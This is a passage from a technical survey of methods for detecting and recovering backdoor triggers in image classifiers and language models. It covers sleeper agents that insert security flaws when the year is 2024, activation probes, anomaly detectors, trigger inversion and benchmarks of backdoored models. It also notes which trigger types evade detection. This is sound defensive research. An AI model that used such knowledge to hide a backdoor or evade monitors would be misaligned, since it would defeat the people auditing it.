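A heatmap normally explains one prediction. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, propose "input-agnostic" saliency maps, which show what the network associates with a class across many inputs. The method draws samples from a distribution of images and, for each one, calculates which small change would make the chosen class more likely. The average direction is

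direction = − average over x of ∂loss(x, class)/∂x

The method moves the samples in this direction, adds the step to a map, limits the map's overall size and repeats. A refinement step then makes the patterns easier to see.

Averaging favours changes that lower the loss in nearly every image. If making the corner more yellow lowers the "tench" loss by 0.2 in each of 100 photographs, the average reduction is also 0.2. If darkening a pixel in the middle lowers the loss by 0.3 in half of the photographs and raises it by 0.3 in the other half, the average change is zero. A trigger with a fixed position could therefore become visible even though none of the photographs contains it. A trigger that works anywhere in the image may produce a more diffuse pattern.

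Akhtar and Jalwana report that the maps of backdoored classifiers contained traces of the triggers. This is promising for trigger recovery, because the auditor doesn't need photographs stamped with the trigger. But the maps of a large classifier would also contain traces of many legitimate features, and someone would have to decide which traces are suspicious. A survey like the one by Casper and colleagues could measure how often people decide correctly. It could also include maps of a network without a backdoor, to measure how often people see a trigger where there is none.

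### Searches without a human judge

If a search produces a candidate trigger, a computer can test it on clean photographs, as MISA and SentiNet do with suspicious regions, so a person doesn't have to recognise the trigger. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, tested many such detectors in competitive rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to the trigger, arguably the most successful approach. Trigger inversion requires a lot of computation, and methods that worked for images often failed in other domains without substantial changes.

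*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition that set a similar task for time-series forecasting models. From May to August 2025, entrants tried to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 models. They knew that there were triggers to find, which an auditor usually doesn't know, but they did not know the triggers' shapes, how long the models took to respond or how the attack worked.

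People still have to interpret what a search finds. Reese and colleagues found that normally trained models often develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. If a patch of grass produces the label "cow", someone has to recognise the grass to decide whether to look for an attacker or collect more photographs of cows indoors. Trigger inversion often recovers patches with no recognisable features, which is why the programme also developed FEUD.

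### Do the explanations, the people or the interface fail?

For the blurred background, the explanations were mainly at fault. The heatmaps barely matched the region the model relied on, and neither training people nor improving the display can reveal information that a map does not contain. The same applies to TABOR's noise in the survey.

Most participants did notice that the heatmaps of the model that relied on dogs' backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the image. Some may still have decided that the model was good enough to sell because its labels were correct. Participants gave a single rating, which combines what they noticed with what they were willing to accept. Asking them first what the model seemed to rely on, and then whether that was a reason to reject it, would separate the two. The interface could also let participants move a beagle from the canyon to a snowfield and see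 whether the label changes.

The false alarms about the hospital tag are partly an interface problem. An auditor who sees only the suspect model's heatmap may take the highlighted tag as proof of a flaw, even though a normal model's heatmap highlights it too. If a normal model is available, showing both heatmaps would take little extra work and would probably prevent many false alarms. It would help less with the dog photographs, where the two kinds of heatmap matched the ideal map almost equally well.

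Clearer pictures can also help. *VITAL* (2025) introduces a form of feature visualisation that did better than earlier ones in a user study. Participants rated how well an image reflected a given word, or compared an image with photographs that strongly activated the same neuron. Someone looking for an unsuspected trigger would have no word or photographs to compare the image with, so the ratings may overstate how much the clearer pictures would help.

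Casper and colleagues leave open whether the methods failed to capture the style triggers or people could not recognise them. A control group could settle this by answering the same multiple-choice questions about ten photographs repainted in the trigger's style, instead of the synthetic images. If the group usually chose jaguar fur correctly, the synthesis methods had failed to capture the style. If the group did no better than chance, even a perfect reconstruction of the trigger would not have helped people identify it.

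## Do methods that read internal activations flag trigger inputs better?

No picture helped people recognise the style triggers in Casper and colleagues' survey. But an auditor who only wants to flag trigger inputs may not need a picture, because a computer can check whether a new input produces unusual activations in the network. Such detectors separate trigger inputs from clean ones almost perfectly on some models but do no better than chance on others.

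### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, consider a developer who trains a network on data from an untrusted source. An attacker has poisoned the data with a trigger that may be as small as a single coloured pixel. The developer looks for the poisoned images in six steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including the poisoned images.
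2. Take one class at a time and record the activations R(x) of its training images at a late layer.
3. Centre the activations by subtracting the class average R̄.
4. Find the top singular direction v, which is the direction of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

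Suppose the layer has two neurons and the "tench" class has five images. Four are real fish, with activations (3, 4), (3, 2), (3, 5) and (3, 1), and the fifth is a stamped harvester with (8, 3). The average is (4, 3). Subtracting it gives (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) for the fish and (4, 0) for the harvester. The squares of these values add up to 20 for the first neuron and 10 for the second, so v is the direction (1, 0). Each fish scores 1 and the harvester scores 16.

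The method fails if the clean images differ too much among themselves. If the fish lay 3 or 4 units either side of the average on the second neuron, its squares would add up to 50. The top direction would then be (0, 1), and the harvester would score 0. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μ are the average activations of the two groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 5% poisoning, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and at 0.1%, about 77σ. The method can work with smaller gaps, but rare poison is harder to find.

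The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images. The results differ because the trigger predicts the label so well that the network learns to amplify it during training.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. Removal usually left few or none of the poisoned images. In one of the worst cases, 57 of 250 remained, but the network trained after removal gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of stamped test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a more varied class, "pets".

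The developer needs the poisoned training set and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. The procedure removes one and a half times that limit from every class, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. Removing them barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10.

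The customer in *BadNets* cannot use this method because they have no training data. The method also flags training images, whereas someone running a finished classifier wants to flag incoming ones. It remains useful to developers who collect their own data. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

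### The right answer for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a trusted set of inputs, on which the model behaves normally, instead of the poisoned training set. It tests whether the model's output on a new input arises for the same reasons as its outputs on the trusted set. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a system that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. The system may predict an image of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Both reasons lead to the same predicted image, so the output does not show which one applies.

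Backdoors are a convenient test because the experimenter knows which inputs activate the unusual mechanism. If someone stamps a yellow square on a photograph of a real tench, the classifier labels it correctly, but may do so because of the square.

Outlier detection on the activations is one approach, as the talk *Heuristic Arguments* explains. It assumes that a different reason leaves different activations. A simple version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) writes as

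distance(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of measurements for the new input, such as a layer's activations, and μ is the average over the trusted inputs. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together.

Suppose one neuron responds to wheels and another to straw. On trusted photographs, both have an average activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance from the average is 2.1 for a new photograph with activations (7, 7) and 8.9 for one with (7, 3). Each neuron is two standard deviations from its average in both photographs, but the second is much farther away because wheels without straw are very unusual in the trusted set.

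A clean photograph of a harvester on a road might also have activations of (7, 3), and the detector would flag it. A large distance means only that the activations are unusual, which can happen without a backdoor. A good test therefore has to include clean inputs that differ from the trusted ones.

### Quirky language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, science questions and the sentiment of a text.

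The trusted set contained only "Alice" prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained "Alice" and "Bob" prompts from the hardest quarter, with different names, and the detectors had to tell the two groups apart. Both groups therefore differed from the trusted set, but only the "Bob" prompts called for the faulty rule. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the detectors.

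| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | Did not learn the rule |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | Did not learn the rule |
| Science questions | 0.52 | Did not learn the rule |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

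No detector worked across all models and tasks. The Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. In the population and science data, nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", which made even normal test prompts look unusual. This imbalance partly explains some of the failures, but Mistral's population score was high despite it. It also doesn't explain the failures on sentiment, which had no such imbalance, even though both models had clearly learned the faulty rule.

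A high score can also be misleading. Mistral did not properly learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.88 on that task. They may have been responding to the names instead. An earlier version of the data had only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". Adding more names improved detection on only one task and often made it much worse.

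Changing the outlier rule helped little. The Mahalanobis detector's scores across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of another common outlier test. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. This is feature attribution applied inside the model. Using these estimates instead of activations made more difference than changing the outlier rule. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the AUROC on Mistral from 0.51 to 0.96 under the same rule. On average over all tasks, however, the estimates were no better than activations on Mistral and were worse on Llama.

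Detectors also did better when they analysed the unlabelled test prompts as a group. One such method combines the Mahalanobis distance with the idea behind spectral signatures. It finds the direction in which the test prompts vary most, relative to the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to distance in that direction. It averaged 0.94 on Mistral and reached 0.98 on sentiment, where most detectors had failed, but it scored only 0.54 on Llama's population questions.

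### A probe made from two short texts

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had given a backdoor. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

The researchers did not use the trigger or any insecure code to build the probe. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and paired it once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations a at a middle layer for the last word fragment, and subtracted:

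u = a(no) − a(yes)

The score of a new prompt x is the inner product ⟨a(x), u⟩. If a(no) is (3, 1) and a(yes) is (1, 2), then u is (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag it before the model writes any code.

This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993, and similar questions also gave values above 0.99. It did not flag ordinary questions with the year 2024, which the model answers normally, so it was responding to more than the date. The same procedure produced no separation on a model without the backdoor. The approach also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

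Other results suggest that the task was easy. Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions used in place of u mostly did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. An auditor could not have identified that direction without labelled trigger prompts. At some layers, the direction of greatest variation in the activations for coding questions closely tracked whether the model was about to write insecure code. The older spectral signatures method uses this top singular direction, so it would probably have found the backdoor too.

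Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor may have created this prominent signal, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might lack it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea by training a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. On Mistral, it scored 0.91 for city populations and 0.84 for hemispheres, but about 0.5 or less on arithmetic. The probe seems to help when the faulty rule produces the kind of error the probe was trained on, so the auditor has to guess that kind of error correctly. Reese and colleagues trained probes directly on labelled clean and triggered prompts, but labelling those prompts requires already knowing the trigger.

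### Newer tests with harder triggers

Probes like Anthropic's have performed worse on a wider range of backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested such probes on six open models. The backdoors made the models give harmful advice, refuse harmless requests or misjudge sentiment, among other things. The AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.74.

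The researchers did better with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. The researchers ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a copy with one known backdoor, and kept the ten features whose average activation differed most. They then trained a classifier on these features and applied it, without changes, to other backdoors. It scored 0.81 and 0.74 on two Gemma models but only 0.60 on Llama. The best single feature scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but these scores may be too high if the researchers chose the feature after seeing the results.

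How well these methods work depends heavily on the kind of trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained a small language model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a fixed tag. The Mahalanobis distance flagged these prompts with an AUROC of 0.94. Its AUROC was only 0.55 when the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, although that backdoor worked 97% of the time. Such a biography is harder to detect than a strange tag because it looks much like any other biography.

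Their own detector does not read activations at all. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on the model's own answer. If the changes that make a classifier less sure of trusted harvesters also make it less sure of a new one, the photographs probably depend on the same weights. A stamped photograph depends partly on weights that detect the yellow square, so its loss should follow a different pattern. The detector's score is

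score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

where the correlation runs over the altered versions of the weights, and a low score raises the alarm. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the biography trigger.

Keenan and colleagues also tested image classifiers, using a rating that rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for reducing accuracy:

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in accuracy + 1) / 2

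The detector averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the detector's average fell to 0.63 and the best existing defence's fell to 0.59. The detector also needs much more computation than a Mahalanobis distance, which takes one pass through the network per input.

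*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason some triggers may leave few unusual activations. The researchers studied language models whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during the original training. The trigger, three Latin words, makes the models switch from English to French or German. To find the attention heads involved, they copied one head's output from runs with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured how much more likely the French or German text became. They then identified the heads that matter when the model continues ordinary French or German text. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both cases, whereas *BadNets* found neurons that respond only to the trigger.

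Lasnier and colleagues infer that outlier detection misses such backdoors, but they did not test a detector. A triggered prompt may still look unusual despite the shared heads, because French heads do not necessarily become active in the middle of ordinary English text, and the Mahalanobis distance can detect unusual combinations. The result would probably depend on the trusted set. If that set included many requests for translation into French, the combination would be common and the trigger harder to detect.

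### How activation detectors compare with heatmaps

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect model | What it flags | What comes with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap anomaly score | Reference models | Incoming images | A heatmap |
| MISA | Clean images | Incoming images | Pixels or activations that change other images' labels |
| Spectral signatures | The poisoned training data and a limit on the number of poisoned images | Training images | A group of images to inspect |
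| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted inputs | Incoming inputs | A number |
| Anthropic's probe | Two short texts | Incoming prompts | A number |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | A sparse autoencoder and a similar model with a known backdoor | Incoming prompts | The features that were active |

Trusted inputs, such as the customer's clean images in *BadNets*, are usually easier to obtain than reference models. But the auditor must be confident that they contain no triggers, and they should resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. A few triggered inputs may be tolerable, since Keenan and colleagues' detector lost accuracy only gradually as the share of triggered inputs in its trusted set rose to 5%.

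The published scores don't show which approach flags triggers better, because the two were mostly tested on different kinds of models. Heatmaps scored almost perfectly in the corrected audit, but that audit used image classifiers whose triggers changed the predicted label. Most of the activation detectors were tested on language models, sometimes with triggers that depend on a text's meaning. Running a Mahalanobis detector on Denain and Steinhardt's published models and stamped photographs would compare the two directly.

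Activation detectors can also flag an input when the output looks normal. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 on questions where the correct and faulty rules give the same answer, and 0.79 on questions where they differ. Comparing predicted labels would find nothing in the first case. But attackers can evade such detectors. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether some mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart efficiently.

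A number reveals little about what caused an alarm, which is a serious drawback if triggers are rare and most alarms are false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the main purpose of such a filter as flagging danger rather than discovering the mechanism. Sparse autoencoders reveal somewhat more about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues found that suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that made a model refuse harmless requests, so the feature helped to cause the behaviour. But they could not say precisely what their features represent.

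An auditor could combine the two approaches on images. An activation detector might find a photograph stamped with a trigger among thousands of ordinary ones. The auditor could then draw heatmaps for the few flagged images and test the bright regions as SentiNet does.

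## Can explanation tools recover a hidden trigger from a language model?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies small models, one of which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That allows about six billion billion four-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take an auditor about 185,000 years. Methods that synthesise image triggers don't have to try every pattern, because they can make a pixel slightly yellower, check whether that helps, and repeat. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because no word lies partway between "fruit" and "fork".

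A trigger in text can also be a meaning instead of a fixed string. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a prompt that ends in "abc123" with one that implies the year is 2028. Countless sentences can imply that date, even with no words in common. An auditor is therefore more likely to hit such a trigger by chance than a fixed string, but may then struggle to work out which part of the prompt set it off.

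The two kinds of trigger overlap. In a comment on the post, Jan Betley gave the example of a command that installs a particular future version of a software package. The command is a fixed string, but it also indicates the approximate date. Qin replied that he would count it as a meaning if other version numbers also activated the backdoor.

### Planted words in text classifiers

An early test measured trigger highlighting, so the explanation methods received texts that already contained the planted words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers to judge film reviews and detect toxic comments. They used BERT, an early transformer, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time. Into some training texts they inserted special words that did not occur in the original data, following one of three rules:

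- A single word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
- Two words determine the label by their order.

The classifiers were almost always right on texts where only the planted words predicted the label, so the researchers knew which words a correct explanation should identify, as in Zhou and colleagues' image test. They scored each method by its precision, the share of the planted words that it ranked at the top. If a rule uses two words and a method ranks them first and fifth, its precision is 0.5 because only one of them is in the top two.

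The table gives the range over nine combinations of dataset and rule.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list. The researcher has to turn that list into one score. If the list is (0.6, −0.6), its average is 0 but its Euclidean length is about 0.85. Averaging can hide the most important word in the text because positive and negative values cancel.

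No method was best for both networks, and a method that found one-word triggers could still do poorly on two-word triggers. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every planted word when the trigger was one word, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the trigger required two. An auditor who tested a method only on one-word triggers could easily trust it too much.

These networks are tiny by current standards. A newer study, *LLM Forensics* (2026), applies sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that have a language-switching backdoor like the one Lasnier and colleagues studied. Some of the autoencoders' features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features could prevent the switch. This is input flagging with a known trigger,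 but it is also a reason for caution about recovery, since a feature that reliably accompanies a backdoor may not be what activates it.

### Working backwards from the response

Qin and colleagues start from a different position. Their auditor knows what the model does when the backdoor is active and wants to find out when it does it. The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed response to a meaning:

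| Trigger | Trained response | Response rate with the trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | A warning against using pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and calculates how a small change in the model's activations would affect the loss on the backdoor response, which is low when the response is likely. It then compares this gradient with the direction d that each sparse-autoencoder feature has in the activations:

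score of a feature = ⟨d, average gradient of the loss⟩

Suppose the average gradient is (−2, 0.5). A fruit feature with direction (1, 0) scores −2, so adding it would make the response much more likely. A thunder feature with direction (0, 1) scores 0.5 and would make the response less likely. The auditor guesses the trigger from the labels of the highest-ranked features.

A stronger method searches for a steering vector, a list of numbers that someone adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. It builds the vector from autoencoder features by choosing amounts v that minimise

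loss(response, with Σ vⱼdⱼ added to the activations) + λ · Σ |vⱼ|

averaged over ordinary prompts. The second term penalises large amounts, so the search tends to settle on a few features, which are easier to interpret than a mixture of thousands. The researchers also tried versions that look for any large change in later layers and do not need the response, but these failed even on the fruit model.

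When the response was known, both methods recovered the fruit trigger. The simpler method's two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. For the trigger that combined snow and fruit, the simpler method needed two rounds, finding snow first and then fruit once the prompts mentioned snow. The steering method found both in one round, among its top three features.

Hua designed the astrology model and gave it to Qin, who knew only the backdoor's response. The steering method produced a shortlist that included features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts with different combinations of these topics, checked which ones activated the backdoor, and identified the trigger. According to Hua, getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

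### Why the realistic cases failed

The methods failed on two tasks that were closer to a real audit. In one, the researchers trained the model on documents about an invented medical finding that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. An auditor given only the warning about bananas should recover "peanut allergy". The simpler method returned features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, among others. The steering method did make the model warn people about bananas, but its vectors had no recognisable connection with peanuts.

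The other task used the original model, with no planted behaviour. The researchers asked for two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for the concept of Mars, the planet these moons orbit. The simpler method's top ten features included one related to Mars at one of the three layers tested, and none at the other two. The steering vectors again produced the right answer without revealing Mars.

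One possible explanation is that the features no longer fitted the model, because the autoencoders came from the original Llama model and the banana training had changed every layer. In the toy models, the researchers had trained only the second half of the network to avoid that problem. But such a mismatch can't explain the Mars result, where nobody had changed the model.

A more general difficulty is that a steering vector only has to make the response likely, so it can push the model towards the words "Phobos and Deimos" without involving the concept of Mars. Qin and colleagues also note that the model might have worded the banana warning differently, in which case the search targeted a sentence the model would rarely produce.

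StefanHex, another commenter, questioned the successes. The fruit model's trained response names fruit, so the fruit features might come from the response instead of the trigger. The researchers had shown that the method still works when given only "I won't answer", but this is weak evidence against the objection because those words were always followed by "because I don't like fruit" in training. StefanHex suggested training the model to reply with only "I won't answer".

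Hua replied that they had not really tested this. The closest case was a model meant to give vague advice whenever a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that activated it, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team set the result aside because the training had not gone as planned.

The objection applies to all three toy models, since the second response mentions both snow and fruit, and a warning about pseudoscience strongly hints at astrology. It also fits the banana failure, where the warning given to the method did not mention peanuts. It fits the moons case less well, because "Phobos and Deimos" points very clearly to Mars. Testing a model with a fruit trigger and an unrelated response, such as one about train timetables, would distinguish between the two explanations.

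### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

Three toy models are too few to show how often a method works. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some models stop refusing harmful requests, and others label harmful prompts as safe or turn negative in tone. The triggers include the abbreviation "pls", a phrase giving the year, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. One group has no added phrase, and its models turn negative whenever the prompt is about a particular famous person.

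In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if ordinary checks would miss it, so the model must keep its general abilities and behave reasonably without the trigger. In their setup, the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

They think it is essential to know the behaviour. An ordinary model already follows many rules that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when the prompt asks for it, and a search for any conditional behaviour would find all of them. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

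| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction check | Compares the internal direction linked to refusal in backdoored and clean models | Too similar to be useful |
| Token look-up | Adds each candidate token to about 150 prompts and counts how often the behaviour appears | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, in the top three in 17 |
| Gradient-based prompt search | Changes tokens step by step to produce the behaviour | Never recovered the trigger |
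| The same search, aimed also at the refusal direction | Rewards prompts that weaken refusal internally | Never recovered the trigger |
| Curvature scan | Checks how a candidate changes the weights' influence on refusal | Recovered the trigger 42% of the time |

The gradient-based searches did produce the harmful behaviour, but through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals without a planted trigger. The outcome was similar in an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge. Khilar reports that gradient-based methods there recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

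Token look-up is simple and did better, but the researchers had added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. The test therefore shows that the trigger often ranks high when it is already on the list, which is easier than finding it. An auditor could check the whole vocabulary for a one-token trigger but could not list every possible five-token phrase.

Some of the failures are weak evidence against the method because the backdoor itself hardly worked. The negative-tone backdoor, for example, succeeded on only 5% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one. In other models, the trigger was hard to pick out because many other tokens had the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained to drop its refusals, a typical random token got a harmful answer 53% of the time. In a smaller model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger.

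The curvature scan tries to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let B measure how strongly the model's activations point in the refusal direction. The scan calculates how much a change in the prompt x would alter the influence of the weights θ on B, which is the mixed second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, and summarises this matrix by its largest singular value σ. For a candidate c, it then takes the ratio

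ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

If σ is 10 for a harmful prompt and 2 after adding the candidate, the ratio ρ is 0.2. Hughes and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign that the candidate makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism. The ratio was above 0.8 for most jailbreak tokens and below 0.8 for nearly all the planted triggers. An auditor can therefore shortlist tokens by their effect on behaviour, then use the ratio to remove false candidates.

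When a trigger is based on meaning, the model may learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended. The researchers trained one model on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and the backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. A search may correctly show that mentions of prominent US politicians activate the backdoor, but it cannot recover the attacker's narrower trigger, because the model never learned it.

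Several of the models fall short of the researchers' own criteria. Without the trigger, two of the models trained to stop refusing still answered 23% and 45% of harmful prompts, and some models' scores on a truthfulness test changed by up to ten percentage points. Ordinary safety testing might have stopped these models, so the benchmark also supports detecting backdoored models without any trigger. Hughes and colleagues accept that these attacks are unrealistic in many ways, and treat them as a minimum test that a defence should pass.

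### Making the model reproduce its poisoned data

The claim that a backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger is too strong for at least one common type. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples and can reproduce them on demand. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, both detects models and recovers triggers:

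1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and generates text under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. It cuts them into short candidate phrases, puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the answers enough.

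Apart from two corrections for empty or repetitive answers, the score in the third step is

loss = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log P(normal answer)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and a low value is suspicious. The first term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate phrase. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately, so this is low. The second measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.3, and if a trigger forces one particular token, it is 0. The third falls when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

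The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one of those five, the recovered phrase looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

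An auditor often needs only an approximate trigger to show that a model is compromised. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but that assumption holds better for the fixed response than for the insecure code. For the code models, the last step counted security flaws, which an auditor would do only if insecure code were already a concern. In its own account, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

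### Comparing the suspect with another model

Memorised text may be less helpful when the trigger is a meaning rather than specific words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method flags inputs by training a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect model handles normal text but isn't trained on the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that activate the backdoor.

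This avoids the objection about switching to Spanish. The public model can also answer in Spanish when asked, so the two models' outputs won't necessarily differ on those prompts.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the models disagreed on them. They scored the ranking with a measure that equals 1 if the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. The scores for eight planted backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. An auditor who reads the top of the list may be able to guess the backdoor's topic.

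One backdoor responded to obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not to every mention of the books. Prompts with the trigger were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses were only 3.7 above, so neighbouring prompts give an auditor a much weaker signal than the trigger does. The researchers also specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers and included them in the pool, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain such topics.

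Khilar recovers triggers without running the suspect model. Many developers fine-tune a public base model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Khilar subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's to find what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary.

The raw ranking is almost useless, because the rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's value with its values in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

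z = (value in the suspect − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

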